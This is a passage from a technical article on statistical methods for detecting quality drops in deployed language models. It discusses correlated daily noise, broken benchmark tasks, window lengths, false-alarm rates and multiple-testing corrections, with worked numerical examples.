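The term in square brackets is the variance inflation factor. Even a tiny correlation matters when n is large. Suppose each day's conditions shift the pass rate on every task by the same amount, and these shifts have a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between two tasks is then only 0.0037. The next table shows the standard error of one day's pass rate, with the rest of the noise calculated from the coin-toss formula.

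| Tasks in one day | Standard error if independent | Standard error with shared daily shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0 points | 7.6 points |
| 350 | 2.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,500 | 1.3 points | 3.3 points |

Adding more tasks on the same day can't reduce the standard error below 3 points. Press proposes 1,500 or more task runs a day, but with 1,500 the gap needed for a daily alarm would be 6.4 points, instead of the 2.5 given by the simple formula. Spreading tasks over several days works better because the daily shifts partly cancel. If the shifts are independent, 350 tasks have a standard error of 2.9 points when spread over seven days, compared with 4.0 when run on one day.

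The monitor's own computers can shift many scores at once. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with different limits on memory and processing power. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. On SWE-bench, giving the agent five times the memory raised the pass rate by only 1.54 points. Anthropic had also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, but had not measured the effect. It recommended running tests at several times of day and on several days.

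The provider's servers are another possible cause. In January 2026 a configuration error overloaded some of the servers for Claude Opus 4.5, causing errors and poor service for about two hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). If a monitor spreads 50 tasks evenly over the day, about four would fall within those two hours. If it runs them all in one batch, the fault could affect every task or none. A new harness release can also shift all the scores until the next release. Whether these shifts count as noise depends on what the operator wants to know. Someone checking whether the provider has replaced the model's weights would want to exclude the effects of an overloaded server, but a paying customer may want an alarm about them.

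Evidence for regular daily swings is weaker than some reports suggest. Siegel (2025), in *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals*, wrote that results of identical tests at Scale AI could swing by up to 15% from one day to the next, and attributed this to how servers batch requests. With only 50 tasks a day, two days' scores would differ by at least 15 points about one time in eight by chance alone.

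For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. They attributed about 20% of the variance in its average scores to daily and weekly rhythms. But the score for a single answer had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.260²/10, or about 0.0068. The paper's figures imply an actual variance of about 0.0069, so there is almost no extra variance for a rhythm to explain. The analysis also tested about 87 frequencies, each at the 5% level, and found six significant, when about four would be expected by chance.

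If conditions carry over from one day to the next, pooling several days reduces the noise less than the formula predicts. Suppose scores on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.2, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of five with each further day. The standard error of a 7-day pass rate then rises from 2.65 to about 3.15 percentage points, and a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 10%.

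Operators can also create correlation by counting several attempts at one question as separate questions. Suppose a monitor draws 50 new questions a day, with the same mix of difficulty as the example panel, and tries each ten times. Treating the 500 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points. But two attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.4, because both are likely to pass if the question is easy. Applying the inflation factor to each group of ten raises the standard error to 4.8 points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions. Repeated attempts do not cause this problem on a frozen panel, because the questions and their difficulty stay the same.

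Similar questions create the same problem as repeated attempts. When Miller allowed for the correlation between questions about the same passage in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error became 3.05 times as large. For monitoring changes in a model's behaviour, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles different wordings of a question by resampling each question together with all its wordings. It cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

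### Questions that cannot reveal a change

A dead question gives the same result whatever happens to the model. For example, a coding task may fail every solution because its tests require a function name that the instructions never mention. Such a task adds no noise to the daily score, but it can't reveal a decline either.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the source of MarginLab's tasks, were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 34.1%. In some tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions or the instructions left out requirements. In others, the tests were so weak that incomplete solutions could pass, which can hide a decline in quality. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

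Not all broken tasks fail every time. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so at most about 20% could have failed every time. The LessWrong discussion *swe bench pro is even worse* describes a separate audit, which found that 15 to 24% were unsolvable. The upper end of that range fits the pass rate only if models passed some "unsolvable" tasks, perhaps because they had memorised the solutions.

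Suppose 10 of a monitor's 50 tasks always fail and the model passes 70% of the other 40, for an overall score of 56%. If a fault lowers the pass rate on those 40 by 10 points, the overall score falls by only 8. The monitor is exactly as sensitive as one that uses just the 40 working tasks, so a fifth of its budget is wasted. The loss is larger if the operator uses the coin-toss formula, which overestimates the noise in this case.

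Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama 8B ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Removing these cut the test almost in half but kept 86 to 89% of the flips that appeared when they ran the model at lower precision. Terminal-Bench 4.0 similarly leaves out tasks that models nearly always pass, and it also has fewer timeouts and errors.

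For monitoring, it is safer to remove questions that always fail than questions that always pass. A question that a healthy model always passes adds no noise, and several sudden failures on such questions are strong evidence of a fault.

### Monitoring on live traffic

An operator can also monitor the requests that users send. These cover what users care about, but they aren't a fixed set of questions, so the score can change when the mix of requests changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model succeeds on 80% of easy requests and 32% of hard ones, and each type makes up half of the traffic. The overall success rate is 56%. If hard requests grow to 60% of the traffic, it falls to 51.2%. The operator can correct for this by giving each type of request a fixed weight, but only if the records show which requests are hard.

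In medicine, the correct answer may also arrive late, and the model's prediction may change it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that predicts whether a patient will need an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. The outcome is not certain until the 30 days have passed, which can delay detection by as much as a month. In the meantime, clinicians who see a high-risk prediction may book a follow-up appointment that prevents the return.

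Suppose the model labels 100 patients as high-risk, and 60 would return without extra care. If follow-up appointments prevent half of these returns, only 30 patients come back, and the model's predictions look half as accurate as they are. As clinicians trust the model more and book more appointments, its score falls further even though the model hasn't changed. Feng and colleagues warn that this bias can increase false alarms or reduce statistical power. Clinicians may also use the model only for difficult cases, or for patients it was not designed for.

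One remedy is to decide at random which patients get a follow-up appointment, so that the model's prediction no longer affects the treatment. Another is to use ordinary hospital records and adjust for how likely each patient was to get a follow-up, which requires knowing what influenced the clinicians' decisions. A frozen panel avoids these problems because the answers are known in advance and the model's output cannot change them, but it can miss a fault that affects only requests unlike those on the panel.

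## How does window length trade noise against delay?

The operator must choose how many days of scores to pool, whether the scores come from a frozen panel or from live traffic. A longer window reduces noise, but after quality drops it still includes scores from before the drop, which make the drop look smaller. A short derivation gives the window length that reveals a lasting drop of a given size soonest.

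### The delay formula

Suppose a monitor runs n tasks a day, whose results each have standard deviation σ, and pools the last w days. Assume for now that the tasks are independent and the operator knows the baseline exactly. The window's pass rate has a standard error of σ/√(nw), so the test raises an alarm when the gap from the baseline exceeds cσ/√(nw).

Now the pass rate falls by δ and stays down. After k days, k of the window's w days come from after the drop, so the window's pass rate has fallen by δk/w on average. This expected gap reaches the threshold when

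δk/w = cσ/√(nw), or k = cσ√w/(δ√n)

The window cannot hold more than w days of low scores, so the formula applies only if k is no larger than w. That condition sets a minimum window length:

w* = (cσ/δ)²/n

In a window shorter than w* days, the expected gap stops growing before it reaches the threshold, so a test usually misses the drop. In a window of exactly w* days, the expected gap reaches the threshold just as the window fills with low scores. In a longer window of w days, the gap takes √(w/w*) times as long to reach the threshold, so w* is the fastest single window for a drop of that size.

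The next table applies the formula to the running example, with 50 tasks a day and c = 3. Each delay is the number of days until the expected gap reaches the threshold.

| Window | Gap needed | 20-point drop | 10-point drop | 4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 14.9 points | 1.5 days | usually missed | usually missed |
| 7 days | 8.0 points | 2.8 days | 5.6 days | usually missed |
| 14 days | 5.6 points | 3.9 days | 7.9 days | usually missed |
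| 30 days | 3.8 points | 5.8 days | 11.5 days | 28.8 days |
| 60 days | 2.7 points | 8.2 days | 16.3 days | 40.8 days |
| Fastest (w*) | equal to the drop | 1.1 days | 4.4 days | 27.7 days |

A 30-day window is nearly ideal for detecting a 4-point drop but takes 2.6 times as long as necessary to detect a 10-point drop. No single length is best for both, so the choice of window depends on the size of drop to be detected. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* notes that tuning such a test well requires prior information about the size of the change. The window length also depends on the threshold, because w* grows with c². The next section explains how to choose c.

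Simulations agree with the formula. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) tested a window of 50 observations on changes of 1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The window found the large change quickly and missed the small one. At c = 3, the formula gives w* as 9 observations for the large change and 225 for the small one, so a window of 50 is long enough for the first change but too short for the second. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2024) also found in simulations that a longer window detected smaller changes but reacted slightly later to large ones.

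If an operator never discards old scores, the window in effect grows every day. Romano and colleagues found that a test that kept all past data did badly when a change came after 9,000 observations, because it averaged the new observations with all the old ones. In the running example, a monitor that pooled all scores since its launch a year earlier would need about 42 days to show a 10-point drop.

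### Even odds are not enough

At w* the expected gap only equals the threshold. Random error pushes the observed gap above or below it about equally often, so when the window has just filled, the test has a 50% chance of raising an alarm. For 80% power, the expected gap must exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors:

w = ((c + 0.84)σ/δ)²/n

At c = 3, this window is 64% longer than w*. It grows from 4.4 days to about 7 for a 10-point drop, and from 28 days to about 45 for a 4-point drop.

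If the drop lasts, a rolling test has more chances to detect it on later days, so even a window that is too short will eventually raise an alarm, but the wait can be very long. A test on single days takes 90 days on average to detect a 5-point drop at c = 3 (see the table in the first section). An 18-day window has a 50% chance of detecting it after 18 days.

For lasting drops in quality, a window that is too long is safer than one that is too short. A window twice as long as w* takes 41% longer to reach a 50% chance of an alarm, but that chance rises to 89% once all the scores in the window come from after the drop. A window half as long as w* has only a 19% chance at that point.

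### Baselines, tolerances and slow declines

Noise in the baseline lengthens the window the operator needs. If the baseline comes from m tasks, and N = (cσ/δ)² is the number of tasks needed with an exact baseline, the window must hold

Nm/(m − N) tasks

With a baseline of 700 tasks, the window for a 10-point drop grows from 222 tasks to 325, or from 4.4 days to 6.5. For a 4-point drop, N is 1,386, which is larger than the baseline, so no window gives even odds of detecting the drop at c = 3. The operator would have to extend the baseline beyond 28 days. In *On the reaction time of moving sum detectors*, Aue, Horváth and colleagues (2012) mathematically analysed the detection delay of this kind of test, which compares a baseline sample with a window of the most recent observations.

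The tolerable deviation Δ that Heinrichs proposed has a similar effect, because only the part of the drop beyond Δ counts as evidence. If the operator in the running example tolerates 2 points, w* rises to 6.9 days for a 10-point drop and to 111 days for a 4-point drop. At 50 tasks a day, a 2-point tolerance is therefore hardly practical for an operator who wants to detect 4-point drops.

In Heinrichs's monitoring rule, a smoothing bandwidth serves as the window length. He recommends choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values on past data and keeping the one that best predicts scores left out of the calculation. This works less well if the past data contain no change, because heavy smoothing then predicts best, even though it slows the detection of later changes.

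Slow declines favour longer windows than sudden drops do. If the pass rate falls by r a day from an exact, fixed baseline, the window's average lags the current pass rate by about w/2 days, and the expected gap reaches the threshold after about

w/2 + cσ/(r√(nw)) days

as long as this is more than w. A longer window increases the lag but lowers the threshold. With a decline of 0.1 points a day, a 7-day window takes about 83 days, while the best length, about 35 days, takes 53. By then the model has lost more than 5 points, so even the best window is slow.

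### Short faults

The formula for w* assumes that the drop lasts. A short fault can end before it lowers a long window's average enough to detect. Suppose the pass rate falls by 20 points for two days. The 30-day average falls by at most 1.3 points, which is about one standard error. The average over just those two days falls by the full 20 points, which is four standard errors for a two-day window.

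For a fault that lasts L days, the signal is strongest when the window is also L days long. A window between w* and L²/w* days long has at least a 50% chance of raising an alarm when it contains as much of the fault as it can. That range is 1.1 to 3.6 days for the two-day fault. For a 10-point drop that lasts a week, it is 4.4 to 11 days, so a weekly window would probably detect the drop and a monthly window probably would not.

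If the fault is shorter than w*, no window has even odds of detecting it. The harness fault in Claude Code in January 2026 affected at most three days of testing. With 50 tasks a day and c = 3, a window would have had even odds of detecting that fault only if the pass rate had fallen by at least 12 points.

*Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that the rolling test seems sensitive to a mismatch between window length and fault duration. The same problem arises when one change soon follows another. *Multiscale change point detection via gradual bandwidth adjustment in moving sum processes* (2021) notes that a window can detect changes in quick succession only if it is short enough not to overlap the next change.

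### Deadlines and missing scores

Some operators can use an alarm only if it comes before a deadline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) monitors the quality of a model's answers during long conversations, using rolling averages of 10, 20 or 30 turns. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns of the change. A 30-turn average still includes turns from before the change until 3 turns before that deadline, while a 20-turn average, the study's main choice, drops them 13 turns before it.

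A deadline of D days also limits how small a drop the operator can detect. The longest window that can fill by the deadline is D days, so the smallest drop with an even chance of detection is cσ/√(nD). In the running example, that is 8 points for a deadline of one week and 3.8 points for 30 days.

A window can cover a fixed number of days or a fixed number of results, and the choice matters when scores are missing. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, a missing score neither enters the window nor moves it forward, so the noise stays constant but the window covers more time. If a quarter of the runs in the running example crashed, a window of 350 scores would cover more than nine days instead of seven. A window with a fixed number of days would become noisier, so the operator would have to raise the required gap.

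### Rolling and disjoint windows

Disjoint windows are an older design than rolling windows. In the control chart that Walter Shewhart described in 1931, a factory inspector takes a batch of N measurements, compares its mean with limits set c standard errors on either side of the target, and then starts a new batch. In the rolling version, called a finite moving average chart, the inspector compares the mean of the latest N measurements with the limits after every new measurement.

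Disjoint windows detect a change more slowly than rolling windows because a change rarely begins on the first day of a window. Suppose an operator tests each calendar week once, on Sunday night, and the pass rate falls by 10 points. If the drop begins on Monday or Tuesday, that week's expected gap is at least 8.6 points, above the 8.0-point threshold. If it begins on Wednesday, the week has only five low days and the expected gap is 7.1 points, so the expected gap doesn't pass the threshold until the end of the following week, 12 days after the drop. The delay averages nine days over the seven possible starting days. A rolling 7-day window takes six days, whichever day the drop begins.

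The delay is worst when the window is just long enough to detect the drop. For an 8-point drop, w* is about seven days, so the operator needs a full week of low scores. If the drop begins on a Tuesday, the first full week ends 13 days later. In general, the wait can be almost 2w days.

Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues (2022), in *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection*, compared disjoint and rolling windows at equal false alarm rates, counting any alarm after a deadline as a miss. They proved that, when false alarms must be very rare, the best disjoint window is half as long as the deadline. At that length, one complete window always fits between the change and the deadline. A rolling window can be as long as the deadline, so it uses twice as much data from after the change.

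Their example was a satellite navigation receiver that must warn an aircraft's crew of a fault within six seconds. The rolling test met the safety standard for faults of at least 3.4 standard deviations, while the disjoint test met it only for faults of at least 4.7. The ratio is 1.38, close to the √2 we would expect from a twofold difference in data. Disjoint windows did better only when the permitted false alarm rate was too high for most practical purposes.

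Egea-Roca and colleagues still see a use for disjoint windows where data arrive in blocks or computing is limited. Neither reason matters much for a monitor that already stores 50 scores a day. However, disjoint windows make the false alarm rate easier to calculate, because their results are independent apart from the shared baseline.

### Several windows at once

An operator who doesn't know how large a change will be or how long it will last can run several windows on the same scores. MarginLab, for example, publishes results for one, seven and 30 days. Each window then needs a higher threshold, because running more windows creates more chances for a false alarm.

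Suppose the operator wants to keep the chance of a false alarm on any given day at 0.27%, the rate that c = 3 gives for one window. Dividing that rate equally among three windows raises c to 3.32 and w* by 22%. With windows of 2, 7 and 35 days, the expected gap reaches the threshold after 1.6 days for a 20-point drop, 6.2 days for a 10-point drop and 34 days for a 4-point drop. With a single 30-day window, it takes 5.8, 11.5 and 28.8 days. Using three windows therefore shortens the delay by four or five days for the two larger drops but lengthens it by about five days for the smallest.

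Dividing the allowance equally is slightly too cautious, because the windows overlap and tend to raise false alarms together. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation of overlapping tests, which checked the first 20 of 100 random numbers at the 5% level, then the first 21, and so on up to all 100. At least one of the 81 tests gave a false alarm in about 23% of simulations, compared with 98.4% expected if the tests were independent.

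Using more windows lets the operator cover a wide range of drop sizes without large gaps between the window lengths. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) used seven windows, each twice as long as the one before, from 2 to 128 observations. The windows were part of a more elaborate test, which stopped as soon as any of them raised an alarm.

In the running example, using seven windows of 2 to 128 days together would raise c to about 3.55 and w* by 40%. For any drop between about 2.2 and 25 points, one of the windows would be at most twice as long as necessary, so the delay would be at most about double that of the ideal single window, whose length the operator could not have known in advance. This seems worthwhile when the size of the drop is uncertain, since a 30-day window alone takes more than five times as long as the ideal one to detect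 a 20-point drop.

Some other methods don't require choosing a window length. The one by Romano and colleagues is equivalent to testing every possible length at once, and a later section explains how such methods work. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) does use a window, but only to estimate what the scores have changed to, so the window can be much shorter than the detection delay.

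### What more tasks a day buy

The required number of tasks, nw*, depends only on the threshold, the noise and the size of the drop. Doubling the tasks per day therefore halves w*, while halving the size of the drop quadruples it. The next table gives w* in days at c = 3.

| Drop | 50 tasks a day | 100 tasks | 300 tasks | 1,500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1.1 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
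| 10 points | 4.4 | 2.2 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 4 points | 27.7 | 13.9 | 4.6 | under 1 |
| 2 points | 111 | 55 | 18.5 | 3.7 |

GardenBench ran about 100 tests a day for two weeks. If a model with a pass rate near 56% got worse halfway through, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues compared the second week with the first at c = 3, they would have even odds of detecting a drop of about 8 points. Two weeks without a clear trend are therefore only weak evidence against smaller changes.

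Running more tasks a day shortens the delay but doesn't make detection cheaper. Detecting a 10-point drop takes about 222 tasks, whether the operator runs them in one day or five, and detecting a 4-point drop takes 1,386. At MarginLab's estimate of $100 to $150 for 50 tasks, the larger drop costs about $440 to $670 to detect and the smaller one about $2,800 to $4,200. Running more tasks a day also costs the operator more during the months when nothing changes.

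Reducing the noise per task has the same effect as adding tasks. Using the example panel from the previous section shortens every w* by 40%, to 2.7 days for a 10-point drop and about 17 days for a 4-point drop.

The shared daily shifts of 3 points from the previous section raise w* for a 4-point drop at 1,500 tasks a day from under one day to six days. Even with unlimited tasks, w* would be at least five days.

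When scoring is expensive, a second model can supply some of the scores. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a question-answering model, with few human labels and increasingly difficult questions. The model's true error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 530 without the second model's scores and at about step 500 with them, which shortened the delay by roughly an eighth.

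Another, much cheaper option is to track the probabilities a model gives to the possible first tokens of its answer, which requires generating only one token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used this method, which was cheap enough to check 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each new result was compared with the mean and standard deviation of a running window of 100 samples, or about four days. The method found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. A shift in these probabilities doesn't show whether the answers have become better or worse, but an operator could use it to decide when to pay for a large batch of scored tasks.

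## How does repeated testing inflate false alarms?

A daily test on fresh tasks at the 5% level has an average run length of 20 days, as the first section showed. If the model never changes, the operator therefore gets about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one false alarm in d days is

1 − (1 − α)^d

where α is the false alarm rate of one test. For 30 days at 5%, that comes to 79%.

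The time to the first false alarm varies widely, so the average run length is a poor predictor for any one monitor. When the average is 20 days, half of monitors raise their first false alarm within about 14 days. Even at c = 3, where the average is 370 days, about 8% of monitors raise one in their first month.

This formula holds only if every test uses new data. It doesn't apply when an operator pools all scores since the start or uses a rolling window, because each day's test then uses mostly the same scores as the day before.

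### Repeated looks at accumulating data

Medical statisticians studied the pooling design first, because doctors want to check a trial's results while patients are still joining it. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of at least one false positive when researchers test all the data so far at the 5% level after each new batch. The last column of the table shows the chance if each test used only new data.

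| Number of tests | Accumulating data | Fresh data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |

Accumulating data give fewer false alarms because neighbouring tests share most of their scores. But the risk of a false alarm keeps rising, by 18 percentage points between 10 and 100 tests and by another 16 between 100 and 1,000. When the data have grown tenfold, nine-tenths of them are new, so z is close to a new draw, with another chance of crossing the threshold. The data can grow tenfold any number of times, so z eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

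By the law of the iterated logarithm, z keeps returning to levels close to √(2 ln ln n) as the number of results n grows. This expression grows without limit, but extremely slowly. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who estimated that a researcher would have to sample for "billions of years" to be reasonably sure of reaching three standard errors. An eventual false alarm is therefore certain but of little practical concern at c = 3, whereas at c = 1.96 it is a practical problem, as the table shows.

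When there are few results, repeated testing produces fewer false alarms with pass/fail scores than with normally distributed data. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced part of the 1969 paper by simulation, testing after every pass or fail. After 100 results, 23% of the simulations had produced a false positive, compared with 37% for normally distributed data. One reason is that five passes in a row have a p-value of 0.06, so no test before the sixth result can be significant. A monitor that adds 50 results at a time should be closer to the figure for normally distributed data.

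Pocock's remedy is to make each test stricter. For ten tests, a significance level of 1.06% each (c = 2.56) brings the overall risk back to 5%. He applied the method to a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses, each requiring p < 0.0158 for significance. By the end of the trial, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other, giving a p-value of about 0.04. Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive", although it would have been significant at the 5% level if only one test had been planned.

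This remedy requires researchers to decide the number of tests beforehand, but a monitor of a deployed model usually has no planned end. A later section covers tests that stay valid no matter how often the operator checks the results.

### Clusters of false alarms from rolling windows

Reusing data across tests makes false positives cluster without changing their average number. In Ackerman and colleagues' simulation of 81 overlapping tests, the average was 4.1 false positives per series, the same as for independent tests. But they all fell in 23% of the series, which had about 18 each.

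Rolling windows produce clusters for the same reason. The pass rates of two windows that start k days apart have a correlation of 1 − k/w, so today's 30-day figure has a correlation of 0.97 with tomorrow's. If chance pushes the figure over the threshold today, it will probably still be there tomorrow. An operator would investigate such a cluster once, so the useful quantity is the time between clusters. For a two-sided test with an exactly known baseline, it is roughly

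w / (2cφ(c)) days

where φ(c) = e^(−c²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the normal curve at c. The formula comes from a result that Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2018), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums*, take from earlier work: crossings of a high threshold on one side occur at a rate of about cφ(c) per window length. A two-sided test doubles the rate. For a 30-day window, the formula gives about 130 days at c = 1.96, 400 at c = 2.58 and 1,100 at c = 3.

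These figures are too low for high thresholds because the formula assumes continuous checking, whereas daily checks miss brief crossings in between. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2019), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables*, simulated one-sided tests at separate time steps. At c = 3, a 50-step window took 5,085 steps on average to raise a false alarm, compared with 3,761 from the formula. For a ten-step window, the simulated average was 1,550 steps, compared with 752 from the formula. Their correction, in effect, adds 0.82/√w to the threshold in the formula.

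The next table gives approximate average run lengths in days for a two-sided test. The figures for the longer windows are estimates from those simulations and that correction.

| Window, tested daily | c = 1.96 | c = 2.58 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 100 | 370 |
| 7 days | 45 | 190 | 630 |
| 30 days | 140 | 550 | 1,700 |

All of this assumes that days are independent and the baseline is exact. If either assumption fails, false alarms can be much more frequent. The shape of the noise distribution matters less. In one set of simulations at c = 3, the chance of a false alarm was 7.9% with normally distributed noise and 9.2% with noise that had more extreme values.

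At c = 1.96, an unchanged model's score is over the threshold on 5% of days, so if a 30-day window raises a false alarm every 140 days, each alarm lasts about seven days. The first and last of those seven windows share 24 of their 30 days, so the daily alarms rest on mostly the same data, though someone watching a public chart may count them as seven confirmations.

MarginLab's tracker tests three windows at the 5% level. If its baseline were exact and its results varied only as coin tosses would, it would raise a false alarm in at least one window about every 13 to 20 days, and in the 30-day window alone two or three times a year. A single 30-day alarm, like the one in January 2026, is therefore weak evidence of a decline on its own.

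### Many models and many metrics

Watching several models, test suites or metrics further increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an operator tests 20 independent series every day at the 5% level. If nothing changes, the operator should expect an average of one false alarm a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 64%. Even at c = 3, the operator should expect about 20 false alarms a year across all the series.

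All 75 detectors on the public tracker AI Stupid Level raised no alarm. If each were an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of no false alarms in a single round would be about 2%. The detectors are therefore probably either stricter than that or strongly correlated.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level equally among the tests, as the previous section did for three windows. For 20 series, the level for each test becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which raises c from 1.96 to 3.02. The chance of any false alarm that day is then at most 5%, no matter how the series are correlated. But the correction covers only one day, so the average run length for the whole set is still about 20 days. To average one false alarm a year across all 20 series, the operator must also divide by the number of days, which gives a level of 1/(365 × 20), or 0.00014,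 and c = 3.81.

As with overlapping windows, the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when series are correlated, as pass rates and running times from the same tasks often are. It also limits the chance of even one false alarm, whereas *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) suggests that operators often care more about the share of alarms that are false.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. It depends on how often models really change. If an operator gets 18 false alarms and three correct ones in a year, 86% of the alarms are false. With one false alarm and two correct ones, a third are false.

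The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, controls the false discovery rate for a batch of tests. The operator sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/K, where q is the permitted rate. The procedure raises alarms for the series with the k smallest p-values. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest exceed 0.05. With q = 5%, the first five limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.010 and 0.0125. The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure raises four alarms. Bonferroni would raise only the first. The difference matters when one server fault lowers the scores of several models at once.

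In a monitor, though, new p-values arrive every day, and the operator has to act on each one before seeing the next. Online methods therefore adjust the significance level from test to test. One of them, alpha-investing, starts with an error budget, uses part of it on each test and adds some back after each alarm. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and the operator uses a tenth of what remains every day. The first test has a level of about 0.005, or c = 2.8. After 30 days without an alarm, the level has fallen to 0.0002, or c = 3.7.

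So this version becomes less sensitive the longer a model stays stable, which makes it poorly suited to monitoring, where real changes may be months apart. It can also become too quick to raise alarms, because a run of correct ones adds enough to the error budget to allow later alarms based on weak evidence. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) draws on later work that reduces both problems by giving old decisions less weight.

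*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any monitor with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. If no model ever changes, every alarm is false, and an operator who waits for the first alarm will eventually get one. A longer average run length delays that alarm but doesn't lower the rate.

Their alternative is to divide the acceptable error rate by the expected monitoring time. An operator who will accept a 10% false discovery rate over an expected year of monitoring sets the limit at 0.1/365 per day. When nothing changes, this guarantees an average run length of at least 3,650 days, or ten years between false alarms, which is a demanding standard for a monitor with 50 tasks a day.

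### Choosing c from a false-alarm budget

An operator can choose c based on how many false alarms they can investigate each year, rather than using the conventional 5% significance level and accepting however many false alarms result. Dividing that number by the number of series gives a yearly limit for each series, and the operator then finds the c that produces it. If each day's test uses fresh data, the significance level is A/(365K), where A is the number of false alarms allowed per year and K is the number of series. For rolling windows, the operator can use the corrected formula or simulate an unchanged model. The table gives approximate values of c.

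| False alarms allowed | 1-day window | 7-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four a year, one series | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| One a year, one series | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| One a year, shared by 20 series | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

A longer window can use a lower threshold for the same false-alarm rate because its figure changes slowly and has fewer separate chances to cross. The previous section used c = 3 for every window, which made long windows slower to detect a drop than they would be at equal false-alarm rates. With c = 2.4, the expected gap in a 30-day window reaches the threshold 23 days after a 4-point drop, instead of 29 days with c = 3.

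Raising the threshold c from 1.96 to 3 requires about 2.3 times as many tasks for even odds of detecting the same drop, because w* grows with c² and (3/1.96)² ≈ 2.3. At 50 tasks a day, that means 4.4 days of testing instead of 1.9 for a 10-point drop, and 28 days instead of about 12 for a 4-point drop.

Part of this added delay is unavoidable, whatever test the operator uses. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews a proof that, for long average run lengths, the shortest possible worst-case average delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length. In the running example, each tenfold increase in the average run length adds at least about 2.3 days to the delay for a 10-point drop and 14 days for a 4-point drop. Making false alarms very rare therefore adds fairly little delay for an operator who cares only about large drops, but a lot for one who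 wants to detect small ones.

### The case for a loose threshold

A loose threshold makes sense when a missed fault costs more than a wasted investigation. In the one-day test with 50 tasks, lowering c from 3 to 1.96 adds about 17 false alarms a year but shortens the average delay in detecting a 10-point drop from 17 days to 3. If one such drop happens each year, the looser threshold is the better choice when a day of undetected decline costs more than about 1.2 investigations. It might easily cost more than that for a company that relies on the model for its daily work, but probably not for a hobbyist.

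That calculation assumes that every day of delay does the same harm. Halme and Koivunen describe situations in which the damage compounds, such as financial losses or faults that spread through a power grid, and where the penalty for delay should grow exponentially. Harm could compound similarly when an agent's mistakes go into a shared codebase and later work builds on them. On the other hand, a public tracker's false alarm can damage a provider's reputation, and the person who sets the threshold doesn't bear that harm.

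### A fresh sample after the first alarm

An operator can use a loose threshold and still make few false accusations by treating the first alarm only as a reason to collect more data. Suppose the daily test uses c = 1.96. After an alarm, the operator immediately runs 200 fresh tasks and confirms the change only if their results differ from the baseline in the same direction, at a one-sided 5% significance level.

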